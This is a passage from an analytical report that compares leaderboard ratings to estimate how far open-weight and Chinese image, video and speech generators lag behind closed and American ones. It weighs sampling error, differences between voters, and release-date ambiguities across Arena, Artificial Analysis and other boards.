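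Midjourney is the largest gap in the data. It offers no interface through which a tester can easily generate thousands of pictures, and the September table includes only v6, v6.1 and an early v7, omitting v4 (November 2022) and v5 (March 2023). As a result, the table puts Stability AI's open-weight SDXL 135 points ahead of every closed model in July 2023, which is hard to believe. The zero lag in December 2022 may have the same cause, and missing models from later years could also make the measured lag months too short. Measuring lag from public releases also excludes models such as Google's first Imagen, which the company described in 2022 without releasing.

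Exact ties are a separate problem, because a one-point change in rating can then change the lag by months. ByteDance's open-weight Infinity 8B, released in February 2025, has a rating of 874, the same as Midjourney v6, which gives it a backward lag of 14 months. With one more point, its lag would be six months, because the closed models rated just above it came out in August 2024. The table of eight models above therefore omits Infinity.

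Voters in 2026 are also judging old models on prompts chosen for new ones. Many of those prompts require small lettering or a planned layout, which the models of 2022 could barely attempt. The old models' ratings therefore show how useful they are for present-day work. Voters at the time of their release had simpler requests and might have ranked them differently.

The choice of leaderboard matters more than any of this. On 3 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), now called Arena, ranked an open-weight Tencent model fifth with 1154 points and had no OpenAI model in the top nine, so GPT Image 1 was below the Tencent model. In Artificial Analysis's September 2026 votes, however, GPT Image 1 scored 66 points higher than Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. Newer Arena votes still disagree with that order. On 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked HunyuanImage 3.0 42nd and GPT Image 1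 58th for artistic prompts. Since GPT Image 1 determines the lags of both HunyuanImage 3.0 and FLUX.2 [dev], using Arena's votes would make at least HunyuanImage 3.0's lag shorter than five months.

The September table lists ratings of 944 for the downloaded version of HunyuanImage 3.0 and 985 for the version served by Tencent's own cloud. The lag is five months for both, but the 41-point gap between them is larger than most gaps between neighbouring developers.

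Most of the evidence concerns pictures made from text alone, and open-weight models may be closer in editing. In February 2026 GPT Image 1.5 had 1268 points on Artificial Analysis's editing board, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. In May the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's *Image Editing Leaderboard* had 1223 points. It was an instruction-following version of HunyuanImage 3.0, released in January. With a gap of 45 points, it would win 44% of votes against GPT Image 1.5. The same two models are 111 points apart in the September text-to-image table. But the editing scores come from the old public votes and from two different months, so they are only weak evidence of a smaller gap.

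### The closed leaders since April 2025

Among the closed models, OpenAI and Google traded first place, apart from a brief Chinese lead. The table gives the September 2026 ratings and compares each model with the best one that any other company had released in an earlier month.

| Released | Model | Developer | Rating | Margin over best earlier rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 1010 | +95 |
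| Aug 2025 | Nano Banana | Google | 986 | −24 |
| Sep 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 1028 | +18 |
| Nov 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1100 | +72 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 1105 | +5 |
| Feb 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1124 | +19 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 1171 | +47 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1195 | +42 |

Nano Banana made Google popular for image generation, but it never led on these ratings. It brought over 10 million new users to the Gemini app within weeks, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Google's clear lead began with Nano Banana Pro. On Arena's board of 3 December 2025, Google's best model was 77 points ahead of the next company's, close to the 72 in the table.

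OpenAI answered Nano Banana Pro with GPT Image 1.5 within a month. On 16 December, OpenAI's model ranked first on LMArena's leaderboard with 1264 points, 29 more than Google's. By February 2026 its lead was only 11 points, according to OpenEnvision Lab's copy of the leaderboard. Later votes on Artificial Analysis did not separate the two models, as the five-point gap in the table is much smaller than the error. It is doubtful that GPT Image 1.5 was the better model, despite its first place on LMArena.

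The leaderboards also ranked Nano Banana 2 differently. At its launch, it was four points behind GPT Image 1.5 on Artificial Analysis, while an Arena snapshot in CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image* had it 22 points ahead. Nano Banana 2 is also ahead in the September ratings.

GPT Image 2 ranks first on both boards, but by very different margins. Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026), written in late April, puts the model's lead on Arena at over 240 points, the largest in the board's history and equivalent to winning four votes in five. On Artificial Analysis, it led Nano Banana 2 by 84 points in June and 47 in September, and a 47-point lead means winning only 57% of votes. The size of the April 2026 jump therefore depends on who voted and what they asked for.

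OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 on 8 September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes Sunburst as the stronger and Flare as the faster. Artificial Analysis ranked them in the top two places and noted that they took less than half as long as GPT Image 2 to make a picture, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026). OpenAI released GPT Image 2.6 on 4 November, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) presents the model mainly as faster and better at edits and short animations. In Arena's art category of 29 November, the Sunburst version of GPT Image 2.6 was four points behind that of GPT Image 2.5.

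Other closed developers are much closer to OpenAI than open-weight developers are. In August 2026 xAI released Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and Microsoft released MAI-Image-2.6, four months after GPT Image 2 became the first model at their level. Meta's Muse Image, released in July, was five months behind Nano Banana 2. Microsoft has improved fastest. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a 79-point gain over a two-month-old version. Google had no new model above Nano Banana 2 in the September table, and its Nano Banana 2.1 was 13th in Arena's art category in late November.

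### How long a leading model stays unmatched

As of 29 September 2026, open-weight models had gone ten months without matching Nano Banana Pro and five without matching GPT Image 2. GPT Image 2 scored 136 points above Qwen-Image-2.1, so open-weight models were very unlikely to match it soon.

Other closed developers matched Nano Banana Pro far sooner, with GPT Image 1.5 reaching its level after one month. GPT Image 2 has kept its lead longer. In the September table, five months after its release, the nearest model from another company, Grok Imagine Image 2.0, was still 18 points behind. In late November, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 scored 1376 points in Arena's art category, while GPT Image 2 at its medium setting scored 1375. If that result holds across all prompts, a rival took about seven months to match GPT Image 2.

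Open-weight models have since caught up with some older closed leaders, so their full lead times are known. Playground v2.5 matched DALL·E 3 after five months. Infinity 8B tied with Midjourney v6 after 14 months, and Ideogram 4.0 passed GPT Image 1 by one point, also after 14 months. By comparison, Chinese language models took 9.4 months to match OpenAI's o3.

These waits are hard to predict from recent progress. In the ten months to September 2026, the best open-weight rating rose by 3.5 points a month. At that pace, an open model would have needed another year and a half to match Nano Banana Pro, but one matched or nearly matched it in two months.

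Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, published the weights of that model, Ming-Image-0.2-Design, on 25 November 2026. *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (Faisal, 2026) gives its Artificial Analysis rating as 1095, from 4,936 comparisons. Nano Banana Pro was rated 1100 in September. The difference is within the margin of error, so Ming-Image-0.2-Design may have matched Nano Banana Pro 12 months after Nano Banana Pro's release.

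The rating scale may have shifted between September and November. A rating of 1095 would have ranked 13th in September, but it put Ming-Image-0.2-Design only 24th in November. The best closed model was about 169 points ahead, which would put it near 1264, compared with 1195 for the leader in September. New releases explain some of this, but perhaps not all. A shift would barely change the lag estimate, because no closed model before Nano Banana Pro was rated above Seedream 4.0's 1028. If an open-weight model is clearly better than Seedream 4.0 but no better than Nano Banana Pro, its lag is counted from November 2025, whatever its exact score. That puts Ming-Image-0.2-Design about 12 months behind, or 11 if it is slightly better than Nano Banana Pro and level with GPT Image 1.5.

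As a result, the lag grew from ten months to 12 even though the best open-weight rating rose by about 60 points in two months. Google went from 1028 to 1100 in a single release, and followers who take several steps to do the same don't reduce their lag in months until they reach 1100.

### The Chinese lag

Epoch AI found that American models have topped the language-model rankings throughout, but in image generation a Chinese company, ByteDance, has led. Its Seedream 4.0 is rated 18 points above GPT Image 1, which is more than the error, and no American model reached its level until Nano Banana Pro two months later. ByteDance's earlier Seedream 3.0 came out in April 2025, the same month as GPT Image 1, the first American model rated at least as high, so Seedream 3.0's lag was zero to the nearest month.

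China then fell behind, although its developers had not got worse. In April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 Pro was level with Seedream 4.0 and five months behind Nano Banana Pro. In July 2026 Alibaba released Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, rated 1088. Nano Banana Pro was again the first American model at that level, so the Chinese lag was eight months. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, released the same month and rated 1079, gives the same lag. By the end of September no better Chinese model had appeared, and the lag had reached ten months, compared with 5.9 months for Chinese language models at the start of that month.

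Sampling error is unlikely to change the eight-month figure, because every rating from 1029 to 1100 gives November 2025 as the starting point. But the figure slightly overstates the lag, since Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro is only 12 points below Nano Banana Pro, just within the margin of error for that pair, and would win 48% of votes against it.

A change of voters affected the estimated lag less than one might expect here. 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company HiDream ranked second on Artificial Analysis in June 2026, behind only OpenAI. It had the same score as GPT Image 1.5, from December 2025, so it was six months behind. By September it had dropped to 28th place, and the first American model at its new level was Nano Banana Pro, which made the lag seven months. The drop of 26 places added only one month because dozens of models sit within a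 narrow band of ratings. The seven-month estimate is less certain than the six-month one, however, because on the September scores HiDream's model may be no better than GPT Image 1, which would double its lag.

Newer votes suggest that the gap has narrowed. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, absent from the September table, had 1307 points in Arena's art category on 29 November. The earliest American model with a higher score was GPT Image 2, so the lag in that category was seven months at most.

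The best Chinese image models are mostly closed, and the best open-weight image models have often come from other countries. On the September ratings, British, American and German developers held the open-weight lead until February 2025. Chinese companies then led for nine months with Infinity 8B, Qwen Image and HunyuanImage 3.0, until the German FLUX.2 [dev] and later the Canadian Ideogram 4.0 overtook them. Chinese companies regained the lead in September 2026 with Qwen-Image-2.1, followed by MiniMax's H3-Image and then Ming-Image-0.2-Design. 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026) reported that H3-Image ranked first among open-weight models for both generation and editing on 12 November. Treating "Chinese" and "open-weight" as one group often works for language models, but it would have given wrong answers for image models most of the time.

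### Claims of parity in autumn 2026

Developers still announce that their open models have caught up with closed ones. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion parameters and can run on a graphics card from 2020. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reports that its developers said it could beat Google's Nano Banana 2 on their internal benchmarks. Voters on Artificial Analysis rated it 89 points lower than Google's model, so it should win about 37% of votes between the two, which is still impressive for a model that can run on a home computer.

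NVIDIA made a similar case on 25 November with Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's complete system beat GPT Image 2 on five automated tests, including one for business graphics by 86.0 to 83.2, and trailed it on two others. If the five tests were the right measure, the open-weight lag would be seven months. But the downloadable image model is only one component of the system that got those scores, and automated scores have been a poor guide to what people prefer. Blind votes on the downloadable model alone would be better evidence of the lag.

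Ming-Image-0.2-Design did well in Artificial Analysis's votes, but on prompts that suit it. Ant Group built the model for posters, web pages and product pictures, and the prompts include advertising and interface designs. Four days after Ming-Image-0.2-Design's release, Arena still listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model in its art category, at "86% of the frontier score". That percentage makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the zero point of these ratings is arbitrary. The gap is about 200 points, which means Qwen-Image-2.1 would win about one vote in four against the leading model.

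Whether a business can use an open-weight model depends on its licence. Qwen-Image-2.1 is free for research, but businesses need a separate agreement with Alibaba (gen-ai.news, *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models in image generation*, 2026). NVIDIA limits its model to non-commercial research and evaluation. Ming-Image-0.2-Design is aimed at commercial design, according to TechNode's *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work* (2026), and its MIT licence lets anyone sell what they make with it. However, Ant Group tested it on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so a small studio will probably rent it from a hosting service, much as it would a closed model.

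## Video generation: Chinese and American developers since Sora

OpenAI presented Sora, its first video generator, in February 2024. It published sample clips up to a minute long, but only selected testers and artists could use the model. In June 2024 the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou launched a similar generator, Kling, and let people in China apply for access. OpenAI released Sora to paying users that December.

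Whether OpenAI or Kuaishou was ahead depends on whether one compares announcements or releases. OpenAI demonstrated Sora nearly four months before Kuaishou demonstrated its model, but Kuaishou released its model to users six months before OpenAI did. Using announcement dates instead of release dates changes the lag by a few months for language models such as o3, but for Sora it turns a Chinese lead into an American one.

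Both figures assume that Sora and Kling were equally good. Blind votes can't test that, because OpenAI never released the February model to the public. In December it released a faster version, Sora Turbo. On Arena's text-to-video board of 6 March 2026, OpenAI's lowest entry, almost certainly this December version, had 1071 points. Google's lowest had 1166 and was probably Veo 2, which reached the Gemini app in April 2025 according to Sacra's *Sora lost to Google and ByteDance*. Kuaishou's lowest had 1168, but it is probably from 2025 too, so these votes don't compare Sora with the Kling of 2024.

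The lags below run from public releases.

### First place on Arena

Google released Veo 3, which generates sound along with the picture, in May 2025. OpenAI followed with Sora 2 in September and Google with Veo 3.1 in October. The table gives the best American and Chinese ratings on five later Arena boards. Most of these boards list only the companies, so some model names are inferred from release dates and from vote counts in OpenEnvision Lab's copy.

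| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Country ahead | Margin | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Dec 2025 | Veo 3.1, 1382 | Wan 2.5, 1290 | US | 92 | 63% |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, 1370 | Wan 2.5, 1266 | US | 104 | 65% |
| 6 Mar 2026 | Veo 3.1, 1381 | Wan 2.6, 1347 | US | 34 | 55% |
| 12 May 2026 | Veo 3.1, 1372 | Seedance 2.0, 1457 | China | 85 | 62% |
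| 10 Jun 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash, 1527 | Seedance 2.0, 1466 | US | 61 | 59% |

Google was first throughout the winter, but barely ahead of OpenAI. Its margin on Arena's board was 26 points in December, zero on 27 January and 14 in March, with an error of about 20 points. The American lead over China was much clearer. The best Chinese models came from Alibaba, which released Wan 2.6 in December 2025. By May, after almost 25,000 votes, Wan 2.6 had 1341 points, the same as Veo 3 with sound. Veo 3 was seven months older, so China lagged by seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average for Chinese language models.

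ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ended that lag with Seedance 2.0, which it launched in China in February 2026. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) called the model a clear leap ahead of its rivals, based on viral clips, before the leaderboards had properly rated it. The votes later supported this. On Arena's May board, Seedance 2.0 was 199 points above ByteDance's previous model, Seedance 1.5 Pro, which was only two months older. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* put the two models 211 points apart. At either gap, Seedance 2.0 would win about three votes in four against its predecessor. Because the two gaps are so similar, the jump is unlikely to be a quirk of one site.

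Alibaba, like ByteDance, was ahead of the American developers. HappyHorse-1.0, from an Alibaba unit that the boards list as Alibaba-ATH, was second on Arena in May, 63 points above the best American model. By then OpenAI had announced that it would close Sora, which left Google and xAI as the main American competitors.

Google regained first place with Gemini Omni Flash. It announced the model on 19 May and, according to Google's *隆重推出 Gemini Omni*, began offering it the same day in the Gemini app, its film-making tool Flow and YouTube Shorts. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* reports that developers could build the model into their own products six weeks later. Arena's first score for the model, as copied by Agentpedia (2026), was preliminary and based on only 2,649 votes, but the model's 61-point lead over Seedance 2.0 was almost four times the margin of error.

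Measured by release dates, China led for about three months, from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in mid-February to Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May. On Arena, ByteDance ranked first for seven weeks, because Arena added Seedance 2.0 on 21 April and Gemini Omni Flash about 10 June. Customers in the United States had less time with the best model, because ByteDance first offered Seedance 2.0 in China and only later brought it to American users of its editing app CapCut, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

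Google has probably been first on Arena ever since. Arena added the Chinese company MiniMax's H3 to its text-to-video board on 3 August, Seedance 2.5 on 17 August and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 on 4 September. Wan 3.0 entered in the top three, according to the September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reports that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video generation boards on 5 November. In the week of 9–15 November, IT之家 listed Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth.

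By mid-November, Google's second lead had lasted five months on the leaderboard, or six counting from release, assuming no Chinese model briefly took first place in between. No Chinese model seems to have matched the first Gemini Omni Flash on Arena in that time.

Wan 3.0's fall from the top three to eighth shows that early scores can be unreliable. New entries, including Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and an agent version of xAI's Grok Imagine Video, explain some of the fall. But both Seedance models were on the leaderboard before Wan 3.0 arrived. With a Google model in first place, at least one of them must have started below Wan 3.0 and later passed it. An estimate of the Chinese lag made in the first week of September would probably have been too short.

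On Arena, Seedance 2.5 ranks next to the model it replaced, so it has not improved ByteDance's position. Its main additions are clips of up to 30 seconds and support for more reference material. A voter comparing two short clips made from the same text prompt would hardly notice these additions.

Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 is harder to rank because Arena had not listed it by 26 October. The company began closed testing on 28 September, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, and opened the model to everyone on 15 October. Journalists at DoNews compared it with Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview, from the Chinese company Shengshu. They preferred Seedance 2.5 for a fight, an emotional scene, a nine-step dance and a moving flame, and Kling 4.0 for a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls that tests whether a model gets collisions right. The test used too few prompts to establish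 a ranking and included no American model, but it gives no reason to think that Kuaishou took the lead.

### First place on Artificial Analysis

Chinese developers reached the top of Artificial Analysis's boards earlier and have stayed there longer. The Information described a text-to-video board, probably from mid-2025, on which ByteDance ranked first and third, Google ranked second and fourth, and Chinese companies held 14 of the top 20 places. But in December 2025, ByteDance's best model on Arena was 195 points below Google's.

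By 6 April 2026 the top five models on Artificial Analysis's silent-video board were all Chinese, according to a copy kept by Magic Hour (2026). Seedance 2.0 led with 1274 points, followed by models from Skywork, Kuaishou and PixVerse. HappyHorse-1.0 appeared that month while still in a closed test. By June it led the silent-video board with 1357 points to Seedance 2.0's 1273, a gap at which it would win 62% of votes between the two.

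HappyHorse's advantage disappeared when the videos included sound. It led Seedance 2.0 by 12 points on 15 April, according to XPR Media's *Seedance 2.0* (2026), but both scored 1211 in June. The simplest explanation is that HappyHorse made better pictures but Seedance made better sound. The best American model, Veo 3.1, was 117 points behind both.

By about 17 July, HappyHorse-1.0 had dropped out of the top four, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Hedra (2026). Its successor, HappyHorse-1.1, was fourth, 76 points below Seedance 2.0. Version 1.0 had 6,857 votes in June, too many for a few weeks of new votes to lower its score that far. Artificial Analysis probably withdrew it or restarted its vote count. If so, one of the two models behind the Chinese lead of spring 2026 is missing from later tables, and a lag calculated from those tables could be wrong.

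The July copy has Gemini Omni Flash first with 1240 points and Seedance 2.0 second with 1225. This 15-point lead is much smaller than the one on Arena, and means that Gemini Omni Flash would win only about 52% of votes against Seedance 2.0. The two were about level for clips that start from a picture. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* gave Seedance 2.0 1191 points, MiniMax H3 1184 and Gemini Omni Flash 1182. Google therefore had no clear lead over ByteDance in either the July or the August ranking.

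Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 took the top of the leaderboard, apparently Artificial Analysis's, over the summer, according to the blog of Pinggy, a software company (Pinggy, 2026). The post, dated 12 October, doesn't give their ratings. If Seedance 2.5 passed Gemini Omni Flash as soon as ByteDance released it on 31 July, Google's lead lasted until ten weeks after Gemini Omni Flash's release.

The June table on Artificial Analysis is misleading for Chinese lags from before 2026, which also look shorter there than on Arena. Wan 2.6 had 1029 points, and the earliest American model above it is Sora 2 Pro, from September 2025, which gives a lag of three months. Arena's seven months is the better estimate, because the Artificial Analysis table leaves out Veo 3, the model that sets the lag on Arena. The table also dates Veo 3.1 to January 2026, three months after Google first released it, presumably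 because the entry is an updated version.

In the most recent change of leader, MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board, as 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reported on 26 November. The latest reported leaders on Artificial Analysis for text-to-video are the two in Pinggy's October account. So in late autumn an American model led on Arena and a Chinese one on Artificial Analysis.

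### Why the two boards disagree

Seedance 2.0 was on both boards in spring and summer, so it can serve as a reference point. The table shows how far Google's best models were above or below it.

| Google's model | Arena | Artificial Analysis, with sound | Difference between boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | −85 (May) | −117 (June) | 32 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | +61 (June) | +15 (July) | 46 |

Google improved by similar amounts on both boards, 146 points on one and 132 on the other, and the same developer was ahead on both each time. But Google's scores relative to its rivals' are 30 to 50 points higher on Arena than on the other board, compared with a combined error of about 20. A difference of 40 points turns an even contest into a 56–44 one. That doesn't change who is first when a new model is 100 points better than the rest, but it decides who is first when the best models are close.

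The tilt most likely arises because the two sites use different voters and prompts. Arena used to collect its video votes on the chat service Discord and moved them to its website during the winter, hoping to attract a wider range of prompts and languages. The ratings hardly changed. Between the December and January leaderboards, Sora 2 gained 13 points and the faster version of Veo 3 lost 12, both within the margin of error. Discord users therefore don't seem to be the cause of the tilt.

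Sound explains some of the older disagreement between Arena and Artificial Analysis. Arena ranks silent and sound-enabled models together, and the leading American models of 2025 had sound. Google does worse on Artificial Analysis's silent board, where it had no model in the top five in June. But sound can't explain the pattern in the table, because all three models in it generate sound and the Artificial Analysis figures come from the board with audio.

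The choice of models on each leaderboard also matters, though it affects the number of Chinese models near the top more than it affects first place. In June, Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 was level with Google's Veo 3.1 on Artificial Analysis. On Arena's May board, Kuaishou's best entry was 151 points below Google's best and had been listed since December, so Kling 3.0 was almost certainly missing. Arena also listed nothing from Skywork or from Shengshu, the maker of Vidu. These absences partly explain why a count of Chinese models in the top ten would have been lower on Arena.

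The autumn disagreement is larger than the tilt. Arena's voters ranked Seedance 2.5 just behind Seedance 2.0, which was 61 points below Gemini Omni Flash in June. For Seedance 2.5 to beat Gemini Omni Flash on Artificial Analysis, the boards would have to differ by at least about 60 points. One possible cause is that Artificial Analysis changed its voters. Its *Video Model Comparisons* attributes the scores to "validated private evaluators", as on its image board, while the June ratings came from visitors to its site.

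That change reordered at least some video models. In June, the fast version of LTX-2.3, an open-weight model from the Israeli company Lightricks, was 18 points above the Pro version. In November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which uses a new version of the scale, put the Pro version 49 points above the fast one. The new evaluators can't fully explain China's success on Artificial Analysis, though, because Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 led there under the old public vote.

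The order is different again on a third leaderboard, the image-to-video board of SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing group. MiniMax H3 was first on 23 October with 71.46 points, ahead of Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 67.38, Wan 3.0 with 66.63 and Seedance 2.5 with 64.63, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). SuperCLUE gives zero for any task a model refuses or can't complete, and such limits affected both Seedance 2.5 and the Google model. Zeros on one task in 17 would be enough to explain the gap between Google's model and H3, and zeros on one in ten would explain the gap for Seedance 2.5.

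Seedance is especially vulnerable to such a rule. After a clip showing likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt spread online, six Hollywood studios complained, and ByteDance began blocking real faces and copyrighted characters in pictures that CapCut users upload. If Arena's visitors often ask for celebrities, refusals could be reducing Seedance's votes there too, but Arena doesn't publish how often that happens.

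### Open-weight video before MiniMax H3

The first good open-weight video models appeared at about the same time as the public version of Sora. The American start-up Genmo released Mochi 1 in October 2024, and Tencent released HunyuanVideo in early December, a few days before OpenAI released Sora to the public. On Arena's March 2026 leaderboard, Mochi 1 had 999 points and the first version of Sora, a closed model, had 1071. With that gap, Mochi 1 would win about two in five votes against Sora.

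Alibaba then became the main supplier. It published Wan 2.1 in February 2025 and Wan 2.2 that July, both under a licence that allows commercial use. Wan 2.2 is probably the Alibaba entry that had 1126 points on Arena in December 2025, 61 more than the first Sora. Veo 2 is the earliest closed model that scored clearly higher. Wan 2.2 came out three months after Veo 2 reached the Gemini app and seven months after Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024.

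Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best video models with Wan 2.5, in September 2025. Observers sometimes miss this change. SiliconFlow's *Text to Video Models* (2025), for example, names Wan 2.5 as a representative open-weight model, although Arena lists it as proprietary. This mistake would make open models look far better than they were, because on Arena's May 2026 board the closed Wan 2.6 was 208 points above Alibaba's best open model and would win 77% of votes against it.

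Other developers released open-weight models, and several of these developers were not Chinese. In March 2026 the two highest-scoring open-weight models on Arena were a Kandinsky model from the Russian bank Sber, with 1179 points, and a Tencent model, probably HunyuanVideo 1.5, with 1171. Both date from November 2025. The earliest closed model to score higher was Veo 3, from May 2025, so the open-weight models were six months behind.

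Veo 3 was such a large step that even a much better open model would have had about the same lag. If Alibaba had published the weights of Wan 2.6 in December 2025, the best open rating would have risen by about 160 points, but the lag would have been seven months because Wan 2.6 only equals Veo 3. The difference would have been large for people making videos, since Wan 2.6 would win more than 70% of votes against either open model.

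The leading open-weight video models with sound on Artificial Analysis came from Lightricks. LTX-2.3 Fast, released in March 2026, had 976 points in June. The earliest closed model ranked above it was Sora 2 Pro, from September 2025, which gives a lag of six months. The lag would probably have been ten months if the ranking had included Veo 3. By June, LTX-2.3 Fast would have won only 21% of votes against Seedance 2.0, and LTX-2 Pro would have won 22% against HappyHorse-1.0 on silent video.

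Release dates are ambiguous here too. Artificial Analysis dates LTX-2 to October 2025, when Lightricks began selling access, but the company didn't publish the weights until January 2026, so the model was effectively closed until then. The website for HappyHorse-1.0 called the model fully open-source, but its weights were still unavailable in mid-2026, according to RCTV.

### How far MiniMax H3 was behind

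MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026, the same day as ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, and released the weights on 3 August. H3 was much better than any earlier open-weight video model. It has 1159 points on the November scale, 274 more than LTX-2.3 Pro, so it would win 83% of votes between the two.

H3's lag is best measured on the August image-to-video board, which rates H3 and its closed rivals on the same scale. H3 had 1184 points and Seedance 2.0 had 1191. No earlier closed model scored nearly as high, so the backward lag runs from the launch of Seedance 2.0 in mid-February to 3 August, or about five and a half months. Artificial Analysis dates Seedance 2.0 to March, which would make the lag five months.

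H3 could have scored more than 70 points lower without changing this estimate, because the models in fourth and fifth place, at 1111 and 1106, were also newer than Seedance 2.0. But eight more points would have put H3 first, with no lag. Its seven-point gap behind the leader is within the margin of error, so for image-to-video H3 was somewhere between level with the best closed model and five and a half months behind it.

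For text-to-video, the November ratings suggest the shorter end of that range. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises a 13 November ranking, based on Artificial Analysis's votes, with an open-weight model in the top three. That model must be H3, which leads the open-weight table by 35 points. If the two models above it were Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5, then H3 ranked above Seedance 2.0, and the earliest closed model better than H3 came out only three days before H3's weights, so the lag would be practically zero.

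Arena rankings suggest the opposite. In mid-November IT之家 did not name H3 among the Chinese models in the top eight, so H3 must have ranked below Seedance 2.0. If it still ranked above Veo 3.1, its lag on Arena was at least five and a half months. Overall, five to six months is the safer estimate because it doesn't depend on guessing which models ranked above H3 in November and is compatible with H3's lower rank on Arena.

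Direct tests also put H3 close to the best closed models. 虎嗅's *实测MiniMax H3 VS Seedance2.5* (2026) gave it and Seedance 2.5 the same long prompts. In a film about a fox in a museum at night, H3 kept the room and the animal consistent but left out several requested camera movements. Seedance 2.5 carried out most of the movements, but its shots didn't look like the same museum. In a drinks advertisement, H3 again looked better and Seedance 2.5 followed the instructions more exactly. Both failed to make a robot-training video with four synchronised camera views. The reviewer called it a draw, but the models ran in different apps at different resolutions, which makes the comparison less exact.

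The short open-weight lag depends almost entirely on MiniMax. The best open model in the November table with no apparent connection to MiniMax's H3 is LTX-2.5 Fast, released in August, which has 939 points and would win 22% of votes against H3. The other strong entries have H3 in their names, which suggests that their developers built on MiniMax's weights. Pika H3 Flex, from the American start-up Pika, has 1124 points for text prompts. Hyperflow H3, from Video Rebirth, has 1120 points for image prompts in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, compared with 1133 for H3. Neither adaptation is better than H3, though the difference between Hyperflow H3 and H3 is within the margin of error.

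As with images, open-weight models have fallen further behind since the release of H3, which was still the best open-weight video model in Artificial Analysis's November tables. If H3 is no better than Seedance 2.0, open-weight video models were about nine months behind by late November, close to the ten-month lag for images in September.

H3's lag behind Seedance 2.0 is a gap between two Chinese companies. In spring 2026, Chinese developers were ahead of American ones in video generation, while open-weight models were far behind both. For video, as for images, how far Chinese developers lag therefore can't be used to estimate how far open-weight models lag.

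MAGI-2 could soon close the open-weight gap for image-to-video, since Sand.ai says it plans to publish the weights as soon as possible. Until then, MAGI-2 counts as a closed model, and such plans can slip, as they did with HappyHorse-1.0. MAGI-2 took first place only recently, and a comparison by the video platform Higgsfield, cited by 量子位, describes its quality as close to that of the strongest models, not above it. At 480 billion parameters, it is too large for most people to run themselves.

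## Speech: synthesis, recognition and live conversation

Speech covers three tasks, and the gaps between developers differ in each. In text-to-speech synthesis, small specialist companies have often ranked above Google and OpenAI, and the best open-weight model was about ten months behind the closed ones in August 2026. In speech recognition, open-weight models match closed services on short English recordings but have trailed them on long ones. Live conversation requires synthesis, recognition and a language model's reasoning.

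### First place in synthesis

The ratings below come from Artificial Analysis's main speech board, where listeners compare the voices that developers themselves offer. OpenAI and ElevenLabs, a voice company founded in 2022, released the best models of 2023. In May 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax overtook both with Speech-02-HD, according to *Factcheck*, an anonymous page that cites MiniMax's own paper. The page lists Speech-02-HD at about 1164 points and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 at 1116.

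Later votes make that lead look much smaller. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* of 2 August 2026, Speech-02-HD is only 12 points above Multilingual v2 and 7 above OpenAI's TTS-1 HD, from November 2023. Both differences are within the margin of error, so MiniMax's model may only have matched the other two.

Inworld, an American start-up that began with talking characters for video games, came next. Its partner Modular (2025) announced on 7 November 2025 that Inworld's TTS 1 Max ranked first. In January 2026 Inworld released Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, which is 64 points above the best earlier model from another company in the August table. This clear lead, equivalent to winning 59% of votes, lasted three months, until Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS in April.

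From then until August, first place changed hands without any developer getting clearly ahead.

| Board in 2026 | First | Second | Margin |
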